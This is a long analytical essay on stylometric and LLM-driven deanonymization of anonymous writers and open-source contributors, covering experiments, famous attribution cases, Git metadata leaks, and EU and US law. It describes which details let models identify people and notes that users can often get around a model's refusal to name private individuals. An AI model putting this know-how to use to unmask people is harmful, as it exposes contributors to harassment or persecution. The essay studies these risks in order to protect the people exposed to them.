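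These were unusually public people, including many journalists, filmmakers and company founders, so the 48% is weak evidence about ordinary forum users. The type of public record also mattered. When Wen and Li counted only confident answers, the systems identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications often point to one person, while a film credits many actors.

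Wen and Li also tested several ways to protect the interviews. They used 143 interviews that at least one system had already solved, which is why the starting accuracy is so high.

| Version of the interview | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% |
| Remaining names masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

False details protected people better than paraphrasing did, although some models detected the contradictions and disregarded them as transcription errors. Paraphrasing helped too, even though there was no personal style to hide, presumably because it made some details vaguer. A rewrite that preserves every detail would lack that benefit, which may be one reason rewriting gave Reddit users only limited protection in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

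Hiding their style therefore doesn't protect contributors from this method. They would have to leave out or change the facts they mention. Lermen's blog post about the research, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, gives a city, a job, a conference and a niche hobby as examples of details that narrow the search. An open-source contributor can stop mentioning their city and hobby, but can't easily hide which part of a program they know well.

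## Cases in which style was used to name a person

In real cases, investigators usually combine style with other clues, such as a tip or a shared profession, so it is often hard to tell how much the style analysis contributed. Published cases show what people use style analysis for and whom it can hurt, but they are poor evidence of how often it is right, because an analyst who finds no match, or whose test discredits a tip, has little reason to publish.

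### J. K. Rowling and the anonymous tweet

In July 2013 an anonymous Twitter user wrote that J. K. Rowling, who wrote the Harry Potter books, had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The Sunday Times asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, to check the claim. Juola explains in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* that he compared the book with one novel by Rowling and one each by three British women who wrote crime fiction: P. D. James, Val McDermid and Ruth Rendell.

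Juola divided the book into 11 sections and compared four features. The table shows how many sections were closest to each author.

| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling was the closest match in only 22 of the 44 comparisons, and McDermid was clearly the closer match on character n-grams, which are usually one of the better features. Juola still favoured Rowling because she alone came first or second on every feature. Someone who hadn't written the book would have a 1 in 2 chance of finishing in the top two of four candidates on one feature, and so a 1 in 16 chance of doing it on all four features. That assumes the features are independent, but character n-grams and word pairs both depend on vocabulary,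 so the real chance was probably higher.

In *The Rowling Case*, Juola also estimates the chance of missing the true author. If a test picks the right person 80% of the time, and does so at the same rate after a wrong first choice is removed, the true author falls outside the top two in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tests. The chance of this happening at least once in four tests is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%.

The analysis took about half an hour, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and a second analyst at Oxford agreed with it. The newspaper then asked Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed within a day that she was Galbraith. A leak exposed her, since the tip had come from a friend of the wife of a partner at her law firm. The style analysis gave the newspaper a reason to take the tweet seriously. Juola points out in Scientific American that a large difference in style could have discredited the tip.

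Without the tip, the same test would have been useless for identifying Galbraith. Each novelist had a 1 in 16 chance of passing it by coincidence, so about 62 of every 1,000 would have passed.

### How a short list changes the odds

Suppose a much better test always recognises the true author and wrongly matches only 1 other person in 1,000. If it is run on 100,000 contributors, one of whom wrote the anonymous piece, it will match the author and about 100 innocent people (99,999 × 0.001). Each match has about a 1% chance of being right, much as in the earlier example with 10,000 accounts.

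If the investigator has five suspects and knows that one of them wrote the work, the expected number of false matches among the other four is 4 × 0.001 = 0.004. A match is then right about 99.6% of the time.

Often the investigator doesn't know that. If q is the chance that the author is on the list of five, and e is the chance of wrongly matching an innocent suspect, the chance that a match is right is

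q / (q + e(5 − q))

because the list contains 5 − q innocent people on average. The false-match rate may also be higher for suspects than for contributors in general, since suspects often share a profession, a country and a favourite subject.

| Chance that the author is on the list | Match is right if e = 1 in 1,000 | Match is right if e = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | 71% |
| 10% | 95% | 17% |
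| 1% | 67% | 2% |

A short list helps only if the investigator chose the people on it for good reasons other than style. Searching 100,000 contributors for the five most similar writers and then testing those five would mostly repeat the first search.

### Elena Ferrante

Elena Ferrante is the pseudonym of a bestselling Italian novelist who has never publicly confirmed their identity. Tuzzi and Cortelazzo published the proceedings of a September 2017 workshop in Padua on who Ferrante is, and further studies in 2018 and 2020. Several teams at the workshop applied different methods to the same collection of 150 novels by 40 authors, and most found that the novelist Domenico Starnone was the closest match. Starnone has denied being Ferrante.

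The agreement makes it unlikely that the match is a quirk of one method, but all the teams used the same list of candidates. In 2016 a journalist had used financial records to argue that Ferrante was Anita Raja, a translator who is married to Starnone. A collection of novels would not include someone who had published none under her own name, and her husband's books might then be the closest match because the couple shared habits or worked together. Neither Raja nor Starnone has confirmed writing the novels, as Rowling did with hers.

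Juola describes an older example, in which a researcher tested three stories published in 1827 under the name of Edgar Allan Poe's brother Henry. All 15 analyses picked Edgar from eight candidates. The researcher called the results only suggestive, and no one who could confirm them is still alive.

### Satoshi Nakamoto

Whoever created the digital currency Bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and largely disappeared in 2011, leaving a nine-page design paper (the "white paper"), many forum posts and emails, and the original program. The best proof of identity would be a message signed with one of Satoshi's private keys, but nobody has produced one, so analysts have turned to style, with the results below. Nick Szabo, Hal Finney and Adam Back all worked on digital money or related cryptography before Bitcoin.

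| Year | Analysis | Candidates | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Skye Grey, a blogger | Mainly Szabo | Szabo |
| 2014 | Test for *Forbes* magazine | 7, including Szabo | Someone other than Szabo |
| 2014 | Aston University | 11 | Szabo |
| 2024 | Bas van Dorst | More than 75,000 | Declined to name anyone |
| March 2026 | Law firm's study, forum posts | 12,979 | A programmer who had reviewed Bitcoin's code |
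| March 2026 | Law firm's study, white paper | 12,979 | Craig Wright |
| April 2026 | Test for The New York Times | 12 | Back, with Finney almost level |

*Forbes* wanted to check a *Newsweek* story that named Dorian Nakamoto, an engineer in California, as the creator of Bitcoin, which he denied. Another candidate's writing always matched the creator's better than his did. Juola treats this as evidence against the *Newsweek* story, but not as evidence that the other man created Bitcoin, since the real author may not have been among the seven candidates.

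The law firm's study is a real example of the false-match problem. *A Blind Stylometric Search Across 12,979 Authors and 104,901 Texts* (Čarnogurský, 2026) first screened mailing-list authors for habits such as double spaces and British spelling, then used Burrows' Delta, which averages the differences between two writers' use of about 50 common words, measured in standard deviations. Čarnogurský treats a score below 1.0 as "same author". Six people other than Satoshi scored below 1.0 against the forum posts and emails, so if one person wrote those texts, at least five of the six are false matches.

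The method also had trouble with Satoshi. The emails scored 0.83 against a collection that included them, while the best outside candidate scored 0.77. The white paper scored 1.34, about the same as Szabo's writing. Čarnogurský suggests that different people may have written the white paper and the posts, but a formal paper and a forum reply would probably differ even if one person had written both.

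The style comparison ranked Wright first, and his score against the white paper was 1.06, just outside the "same author" range. He had long claimed to be Satoshi, but the High Court in London had already ruled in 2024 that he wasn't and found that he had forged documents on a large scale. The comparison used his blog posts from after 2016, when anyone could read Satoshi's writing and imitate it. Čarnogurský's earlier study, from 2024, used another method and favoured a different person.

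Bitcoin Institute's *Five top contenders in a pool of 12,739* (2026) took the authors in Van Dorst's data who had written enough to compare and ranked them by how closely their style matched Satoshi's. Szabo ranked highest of five well-known suspects, but 594 authors ranked above him. The 20 closest included Italian and Spanish commercial accounts and services that forward anonymous email for many people.

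### The New York Times and Adam Back

The latest major attempt to identify Satoshi appeared in April 2026. In *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*, Carreyrou and Freedman (2026) argue that Satoshi is Adam Back, a British cryptographer who invented a system that Bitcoin builds on. Much of their case concerns his ideas and movements, but they also tried several kinds of style analysis.

Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist, compared the Bitcoin white paper with academic papers by 12 people suspected of writing it. Adam Back's papers were the closest match, barely ahead of Hal Finney's. When Cafiero calculated the distances between texts differently, other suspects ranked above Back. Cafiero called both results inconclusive.

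The reporters then collected posts from three mailing lists and narrowed more than 34,000 users to 620 who had posted at least ten times and discussed digital money. Software found 325 hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing. Back shared 67 of them, and the next closest person shared 38. The reporters also removed everyone who lacked certain habits of Satoshi's until only Back remained. *The NYT Investigation* (2026), an anonymous critique from Who Wrote Bitcoin?, lists seven such filters, which cut the 620 people to 562, 434, 114, 56, 20, 8 and 1.

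I think the critique is right that this is circular. Carreyrou already suspected Back and had looked for habits that Back and Satoshi shared. A suspect will always pass filters made from habits he is known to share, while everyone else may fail at any step. Different filters could have removed Back. Čarnogurský found that Satoshi always wrote "cannot", while Back wrote "can not" 17 times and "cannot" four times.

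The hyphenation count is better evidence, because the software took the errors from Satoshi's writing alone. But Carreyrou decided to count the errors only after noticing that both men misused hyphens.

Rare phrases raise a similar problem. Carreyrou found eight list members who had hyphenated "proof-of-work" as a noun and four who had mentioned an obscure currency called WebMoney, and only Back had done both. If the two groups were random draws from the 620 people, they would overlap about 5% of the time. But Carreyrou's list of Satoshi's words and phrases had more than 100 entries, which can form about 5,000 pairs. Even if only a small share of those pairs were this rare, a few would overlap by chance, and the people who had used both phrases could be people other than Back.

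Back denies being Satoshi. He attributes the similarities to coincidence and to "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests" (Quartz, 2026). In *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing". In December 2026, *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, still described Satoshi's identity as unknown.

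Gutmann (2026), in *MAybe he's Adam Back, maybe not*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, complains that most analysts ignore Bitcoin's code, although several suspects have published code that looks nothing like it. Peter Gutmann has a personal interest, since Čarnogurský's study ranked him second for the forum posts. Callas (2026), in a reply under the same title, agrees that the code doesn't look like Finney's, but thinks Satoshi disguised both code and prose, which would make a match or mismatch in style weak evidence of identity.

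*Who Wrote Bitcoin?* compared 12 coding habits and found that the best match was a programmer with no known connection to cryptography. According to the site, such a comparison identifies a type of developer, in this case someone used to writing Windows programs, but can't identify the person.

Being named can be dangerous even if the name is wrong. Satoshi may own about 1.1 million bitcoins, and critics quoted in CryptoSlate's *Back to Back* warned that the Times article could make Back a target for kidnappers. Peter Todd, a Canadian developer, went into hiding after a 2024 HBO documentary named him as Satoshi. The documentary relied mainly on a forum exchange, but someone wrongly named by a style analysis would face the same risk.

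### Jia Tan

In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor called "Jia Tan" had added it after helping with the project for about two years and becoming a trusted maintainer.

Jia Tan left a long public record of commits and messages, but no published analysis of their style seems to have led to a named person. Public speculation has relied more on the times and time zones of the commits, which an attacker can fake.

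An investigator needs signed work by the right person as well as a large sample of the target's work, and there has been no public tip about Jia Tan comparable to the one about Rowling. Comparing styles might link Jia Tan to another account, but that account could be pseudonymous too. Several people may also have shared the name, in which case the record would mix their styles. As with the forged PHP and ForceMemo commits, it is easier to check whether a change fits an account's history than to find out who made it.

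### Stylometry as evidence in court

*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* reports that courts in the United States and Britain have begun to admit stylometric analyses. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. Since December 2023, the rule's text has stated that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

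Judges also use a checklist from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

The error rate is the hardest item to establish for stylometry because it changes with the language, the amount of text and the choice of candidates. Juola describes an asylum case in which a man said he had written anonymous articles criticising his government and feared arrest and torture if he had to return home. Juola compared the anonymous articles with the man's signed ones and with work by five other columnists. The man had to rank first in two tests. If the tests were independent, which Juola doubts, someone else's work would pass both by chance 1 time in 36.

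The opposite error was much more likely. If each of the two tests was 80% accurate, a man who had told the truth would fail at least one 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Juola admits that the 80% figure was little more than a guess, because there was little research on the articles' language.

A judge can also admit part of an analysis. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI agent describe similarities between known and disputed writings but didn't let him say who had written the disputed ones. The ruling led the linguist Carole Chaski to test common markers of authorship. She found that counts of spelling and grammar errors were unreliable, partly because they reflect a dialect that many people share. Other linguists objected that her test authors lacked social variety. If Chaski is right, shared hyphenation errors are weaker evidence than they seem.

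Police can act on less certain evidence of style, because they can look for other evidence afterwards. In the early 1990s Chaski examined a supposed suicide note for police in North Carolina and concluded that a roommate had probably written it. The roommate later confessed. In 1996 the FBI compared the Unabomber's published manifesto with letters by Theodore Kaczynski, whose brother had recognised the ideas and wording. The comparison helped agents get a warrant to search Kaczynski's cabin, where they found bomb parts.

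No court seems to have published a ruling on whether a classifier's identification of a programmer from source code is reliable enough to admit as evidence. An expert witness would need an error rate for code similar to the code in dispute. For a dispute among colleagues on one large project, the 22% accuracy that Bogomolov and colleagues measured across distant parts of IntelliJ IDEA would be a closer guide than the 95% from programming contests, which would be badly misleading.

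## Interviews, project rules and law on anonymous contribution

Interviews can help show who needs to stay anonymous, which experiments on how often classifiers identify contributors do not. For *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt (2017) interviewed 23 people in 2015. Twelve contributed to online projects and used Tor to hide their location and internet use. The other 11 edited Wikipedia and had thought about their privacy while doing so.

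| Fear | Wikipedia editors (of 11) | Tor users (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or loss of privacy | 3 | 9 |
| Losing a job or an opportunity | 4 | 6 |
| Harm to themselves or their family | 5 | 4 |
| Harassment | 8 | 1 |
| Damage to their reputation | 4 | 2 |

One transgender Tor user had a boss who would rant for hours about people like them. Another began doing some human rights work under separate identities after attackers beat up a friend and threatened the friend's family. Nearly all the harassment of Wikipedia editors with central roles came from other editors. The person trying to identify a contributor may therefore be another volunteer who has no police powers or lawyer.

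### What people stopped doing

Several interviewees had changed what they contributed. One, who was applying to medical schools under their real name, gave up on Wikipedia's abortion article after a few edits, despite having an obstetrics textbook open next to them. Another kept sensitive material off the page about Edward Snowden. A third avoided blocking vandals because they had put a photo and a private phone number on their user page. Two stopped editing because Wikipedia blocks edits made through Tor. Editors can ask for an exemption, but they must explain their risk to employees of the foundation that runs the site.

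Some interviewees already knew that habits could link their accounts. One said that people could compare two accounts' edits and work out that the same person was behind both.

The counts in the table can't show how common these fears are, since the researchers looked for people who cared about privacy. People in the most danger are also missing from the sample. Nobody living in Iran or China volunteered, and some Tor users objected that the researchers had offered to use unencrypted channels such as Skype.

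### Open-source developers

An old name can be a danger to some developers. Frluckaj, Howison and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 trans contributors for *Paradoxes of Openness and Trans Experiences in Open Source Software*. One hadn't updated her GitHub profile because she was sure her parents-in-law watched the account. Others had years of work under a name they no longer used, and had to choose between keeping credit for it and leaving the name behind. One advised developers who might change their gender later not to put their real name in Git records.

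Direct attacks on these contributors were rare in open source, but many of them described subtler hostility. The researchers found 13 of the 21 participants by searching public profiles, so the sample leans towards people who were comfortable being visible.

Starting again under a new account protects someone only if nobody connects it to the old one. Frluckaj and colleagues didn't study stylometry, but stylometry could do the most harm in this case, because the old account supplies signed samples, perhaps in the same language and on the same subjects.

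Surveys give a rough idea of how many developers use pseudonyms. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 63% of 2,926 respondents included their real name in contributions and 26% used a pseudonym that was easy to link to it. Another 9% used one unlinked pseudonym, and 1% took care to use different ones on different platforms. GitHub repeated the survey, and the Open Source Survey (2024) reports that the share contributing under pseudonyms had risen from 12% to 20%. The 12% is close to the total of about 10% who used unlinked pseudonyms in 2017, so it probably leaves out linked ones.

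Support for anonymous code contributions fell from 60% to 51% over the same period. GitHub's *Seven years of open source* (2024) gives sample sizes of 5,500 and 8,400. But the respondents were visitors to open-source repositories who chose to answer, and people who hide their identities may be less willing to fill in a survey.

It is unclear whether developers expect anyone to recognise their code. In *Developers Need Protection, Too*, Díaz Ferreyra, Imine and colleagues (2023) asked 105 developers to imagine that a colleague had published their code from the colleague's own account. According to the results section, 60% thought it at least somewhat likely that someone could trace the code back to them, and 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that someone could infer their gender or other traits from their activity. The abstract ranks these two risks the other way round, so the comparison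 isn't reliable.

### Anonymous code review at Google

In a code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it is added to the shared code. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested the effects of hiding the author's name from the reviewer. In early 2019 they gave Google engineers a browser extension that hid it, and 300 of them reported on 5,217 reviews. After approving each change, the reviewer guessed the author or said they were uncertain.

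The researchers compared ordinary reviews, usually by someone on the author's team, with "readability" reviews, in which someone certified in a programming language checks that the code follows good practice. Google assigns readability reviewers at random from a queue that can contain hundreds of people.

| Reviewer's answer | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right author | 76.6% | 4.6% |
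| Uncertain | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Wrong author | 2.1% | 0.4% |

When reviewers named an author in an ordinary review, they were right about 97% of the time. But most of their evidence probably had little to do with style. The most common explanation, given in 53% of reports, combined the part of the code being changed with the nature of the change, which could include the programming language or style. In 24% of reports, the author and reviewer had been in contact. One reviewer knew from a planning meeting who was working on the change.

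The researchers didn't separate style from the other clues, and Google's mandatory style rules would have hidden some differences in style. The low figure for readability reviews suggests that strangers rarely identified an author from style alone. But unlike a classifier, those reviewers had no signed samples to compare.

Hiding names caused little trouble. Active reviewing time didn't differ significantly from that of a control group, and reviewers asked to see the author's name in only 47 of about 5,160 logged reports. After the study, 31% said that anonymity had made their reviewing fairer, and 1% said it had made it less fair. The experiment didn't measure whether bias fell.

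### How Iran identified Saeed Malekpour

Research on code attribution often cites the danger to programmers under repressive governments. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of an Iranian programmer who received a death sentence for photo-sharing software that pornographic websites had used. The programmer was Saeed Malekpour, a web developer and permanent resident of Canada. Revolutionary Guards arrested him in October 2008 while he was in Tehran to visit his sick father.

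Nobody seems to have identified Malekpour by his coding style. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, the Guards told him that they had found his name on software used by pornography sites. He, his family and human rights groups believe the name was in the credits of a website that used his photo uploader. IBTimes UK's *How Iran's war on internet freedom* (2016), an opinion article, reports that he was told his name appeared in a site's code, but that prosecutors never showed this code in court.

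IranWire cites a website affiliated with the Guards that gave a different account, accusing him of running a large pornographic site under a pseudonym. His wife told reporters that a site had used his software without his knowledge, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Supreme court upholds death sentence for web programmer*. None of these accounts mentions a comparison of code.

The Guards tortured Malekpour into a confession, which state television broadcast. Iran later commuted his death sentence to life in prison, in 2012 according to Global News and in 2014 according to EFF. He escaped while on leave from prison and returned to Canada.

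Malekpour's case is good evidence of what can happen when a government connects someone to a piece of code, even harmless code. It also shows that a name in the credits can be enough to make that connection. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues don't claim that his coding style exposed him. Style analysis would matter for a programmer who has read about Malekpour and leaves their name out of the credits.

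### Sign-offs and real names

Many projects won't accept code from unnamed contributors. DeVault (2023), in *On "real name" policies*, says the reason he hears most often is copyright. If a contributor copies code from an employer, the project may have to remove it, so it wants someone to vouch for where the code came from. Linux developers do this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to show they accept the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

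From 2006, the Linux kernel's instructions for contributors required a real name and ruled out pseudonyms. In *Documentation*, Linux's creator Linus Torvalds (2023) replaced "your real name" with "a known identity". He wrote that the project had always accepted nicknames and that he didn't want the wording to scare people away. The instructions still forbid anonymous contributions.

Torvalds's change separates the need to trace contributors from the need to know their real names. A maintainer with a question about copyright needs to reach the contributor and know which other changes came from them. A stable pseudonym with a working email address can be enough for both.

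Carlson (2025), in *SubmittingPatches*, proposed a similar rule for the Git project that would accept any name that is distinctive, identifying and not misleading. Carlson mentions transgender contributors, people who have experienced harassment, people with famous relatives, and developers whose pseudonyms are better known than their names.

In the discussion of the first draft, Ts'o (2025, *SubmittingPatches*) gave another reason to refuse anonymous work. US and other sanctions restrict dealings with certain organisations, and an anonymous contributor might work for one of them. The concern is reasonable, but it applies almost as strongly to pseudonyms and to false names that look real.

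Some projects rely on a person who knows the contributor. Hyperledger's *What is the policy on accepting DCOs from contributors operating under pseudonyms?* lists several acceptable arrangements, including one in which the maintainer who merges the change knows who the contributor is. The contributor's anonymity then depends on that maintainer keeping the secret. Other projects hardly check. *OpenWrt's verification of contributors' real names* includes the reply "Vibes. Quite literally" to a question about how the router software project verifies names.

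An unverified real-name rule mainly stops honest people. Someone called "heron" who admits that it's a pseudonym may be turned away, while an attacker who invents an ordinary-looking name, such as "Jia Tan", gets through.

### What a commit reveals without style analysis

Git records more than the code. Suppose Ana publishes a change as "heron":

```
Author: heron <heron@example.org>
Date:   Tue Mar 4 23:41:07 2025 +0100

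    Fix crash when the queue is empty

    Signed-off-by: heron <heron@example.org>
```

The `+0100` is the time zone set on her computer, which in March fits much of central Europe and parts of Africa. One late-night commit reveals little, but several hundred would show when she usually works, sleeps and takes holidays. If she used the same email address on a forum in 2015, a search engine may find it faster than a classifier could compare her code.

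Git also stores a second name and date, for whoever last applied the change. The standard log doesn't show them, so someone who edits the visible date can easily forget the other one. If Ana hasn't set a name and email address, Git may build them from her computer's user name and network name.

Committing under the wrong name is hard to undo. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, including the author's name and the hash of the previous commit. Correcting a name in an old commit changes its hash and the hashes of all the commits that build on it, and everyone with a copy of the project has to switch to the new history. Projects can keep a file that makes Git display a new name in place of an old one, but anyone can read both names in that file.

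A sign-off is a line of text that anyone can type, whereas a signed commit carries a cryptographic signature showing that someone with a particular secret key approved it. A key can belong to a pseudonym, so signing doesn't require a legal name. But using the same key for every project links the contributions far more certainly than their style could.

### Trust in the supply chain

Maintainers have good reasons to want to know who contributes to their projects. A popular library may run on millions of computers, and one bad change can reach them all. Git doesn't check the author field, so anybody can enter Linus Torvalds's name and email address in their own copy of a repository.

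Ravich and Fire cite research by Holtgrave and colleagues on 50,328 critical open-source projects, which found that only 2% of users signed all their commits. It also found that weaknesses in how the projects accept contributions would have let attackers take over more than 573,000 email addresses. Signatures prove who approved a change, not who wrote it, and someone who steals a maintainer's key can sign malicious code.

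Detecting stolen accounts is the best argument for stylometry in open source. A detector like the one Ravich and Fire built might flag a thief's commits, and it doesn't need the account holder's legal name, so a project could also run it on pseudonymous accounts. Unfortunately, a model that compares two commits under one name can also compare commits under two names, so someone could use it to link "heron" to Ana's signed work.

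Tran, Champion and colleagues (2020), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, studied edits that Tor users made despite Wikipedia's ban on Tor. Other editors reverted these more often than edits by other unregistered users and first edits by registered users, but the edits were otherwise similar in quality. Wikipedia can undo a bad edit with a click, so its experience doesn't show how much risk a compression library should accept.

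### When text or code is personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An anonymous post is therefore its author's personal data only if it relates to the author and someone can identify them.

Opinions easily meet the first condition. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. It is less clear whether source code meets the condition, because a function that adds up numbers, for example, expresses no opinion. The name and email address in its commit are still personal data if they identify a person.

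Under the GDPR, the second condition depends on all the means that the data holder or someone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person, given factors such as cost, time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court added that a method doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much effort that the risk of identification is insignificant.

The GDPR therefore covers more data as identification gets cheaper. If an investigator needs a week to match an anonymous account to a person, most archives of posts may fall outside the definition of personal data. The web agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost between $1 and $4 per profile, so a company can no longer assume that deleting usernames exempts an archive from the GDPR.

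*EDPS v SRB* also concerned who must be able to identify an author for comments to count as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key linking codes to names. The Court held that such data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The SRB had the key, so it had to tell people in advance who might receive their comments. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the writers.

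Removing the shareholders' names from their comments leaves the wording unchanged, so a recipient with a capable model and public writing by the same shareholders might identify some of them without the key. If this were reasonably likely, the comments would be personal data for that recipient too.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would narrow the definition considerably. The Parliament and the Council must both approve an amendment before it can take effect.

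Supporters can fairly say that a company unable to identify anyone shouldn't have all the duties of one that can. But such a company could treat an archive of anonymous posts as outside the GDPR and pass it to a buyer whose better models and additional samples might let it identify the writers. The buyer would then have duties under the GDPR, though the writers might never learn that it had their posts.

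### Unmasking a speaker in the United States

US law protects anonymous speech mainly through the First Amendment. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", because state law required a name and address on such leaflets. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It mentioned the Federalist Papers, whose authors used a shared pseudonym.

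The protection isn't absolute. Someone who believes that an anonymous post has defamed them can sue an unnamed "Doe" and ask a court to order the platform to reveal the account's details. Many state courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey case about posts on a Yahoo message board. Under that test:

1. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous poster and allow time for a response.
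2. The plaintiff must identify the exact statements at issue.
3. The complaint must describe a valid legal claim.
4. The plaintiff must produce evidence for each part of that claim.
5. The court must weigh the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court dropped the separate balancing step. The court requires plaintiffs to notify the poster and present enough evidence to survive a request for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. Plaintiffs don't have to prove facts they can't know without the poster's identity, such as whether the poster knew a statement was false. Other courts use weaker tests, so a contributor's protection depends partly on where the lawsuit is filed.

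A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code can count as speech too. But disputes over code are often about copyright, and copyright owners have a faster way to identify someone. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a court clerk can issue a subpoena to identify an alleged infringer without a judge first reviewing the evidence. Twitter used this procedure in 2023 to seek the identity of a GitHub user who had posted parts of its source code. The platform or the user can still ask a judge to block such a subpoena.

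### Why a private person with a model is hard to reach

All these American tests apply because a plaintiff needs a court's help to get a platform's records. A plaintiff who pastes a post into a language model and gets a name could sue that person without asking a judge to unmask anybody. Their lawyer would still need a reasonable factual basis for the lawsuit, and one model's answer would be a poor one.

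The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a neighbour, an employer or a blogger from guessing who wrote something. It often protects the blogger's right to publish the guess. Defamation law may help someone the blogger wrongly names, and laws against harassment or threats may apply, but these laws usually help only after the name has spread.

In Europe, the GDPR doesn't cover a person's "purely personal or household" activities, so someone who tries to identify a forum user out of curiosity and tells nobody is probably exempt. Publishing the answer on an open website is different, because the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the same exemption in an earlier law didn't cover a web page about named people that anyone could read. National rules must also include exemptions for journalism, which cover much of what newspapers do when they try to identify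 someone like Satoshi Nakamoto.

An employer can't use the household exemption, so it needs a legal basis to run an anonymous complaint through a model to find out which employee wrote it. Doing so may also break laws that protect whistleblowers. But the employee can't challenge it without finding out that it happened. Asking a platform to identify a user leaves records, and the platform may notify the user. A manager who runs a downloaded model on a laptop leaves no trace that the employee could see, and can give another reason for dismissing the employee.

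### Proposed remedies and their problems

AI companies could train their models to refuse to name private people. This would stop some casual attempts, but the tests of Claude Fable 5.2 showed that users can often get around a refusal, and they can also download a model without such limits. A refusal that worked every time would also block good uses, such as checking a newspaper tip or testing how recognisable one's own writing is.

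Another idea is to limit bulk access to posts and code. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) warns that traceable data may discourage people from contributing, or lead them to choose licences that restrict research on their code. Such a licence would conflict with the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on what people use a program for. Limits on downloading would come late, because many people already have copies, which have already been used to train models. They would also make it harder to build defences against impostors, such as the detector of forged commits, which needed 20 years of Linux history.

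Peer review can change more easily, since one organisation sets the rules. A conference could stop publishing its list of reviewers, because such a list helped Fable 5.2 identify them. But reviewers would lose public credit for unpaid work, and the model still named the right reviewer for more than half of the reviews without the list. For code review, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend hiding the author's name but showing the time zone. They would reveal the name after the review, or earlier if a reviewer needs it and clicks a button. This may reduce bias, but it isn't meant to protect someone who needs lasting anonymity.

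Forte and colleagues describe a technical alternative to blocking Tor. A user registers once and receives a secret credential. Each visit then produces a new ticket that looks random to the website. If the user vandalises a page, the site can ban the holder of that ticket without learning who it is or which other visits were theirs. The cryptography hides the connection between visits, but an investigator could still group the edits by style and subject. The tickets are also designed to hide a contributor's record, which a software project wants to see before trusting that person.

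Contributors can use rewriting tools without anyone's permission. These tools hide some of a person's style, but an investigator who trains a classifier on rewritten text can recover part of it, and the facts in a post remain. One reader of Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* gave the example of a professional who wants to add information about misconduct at a conference anonymously. A model would have to compare the post with the writing of only 50 or 100 people. Rewriting code with a language model can also conflict with sign-off rules. In 2025 QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers, decided to decline AI-generated code because it was unclear how contributors could certify where it came from.

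The remaining option is to warn people. Kelsey Piper, who found that Claude could name her from unpublished drafts, wrote that she mainly didn't want anonymous posters to be surprised. A warning works best before someone has posted anything, but people are least likely to care then. The Wikipedia editors whom Forte and colleagues interviewed usually began to worry only after taking on a prominent role, when their old edits were already public. One editor wished the site would tell newcomers to think seriously about their privacy, but doubted that newcomers would read the advice.
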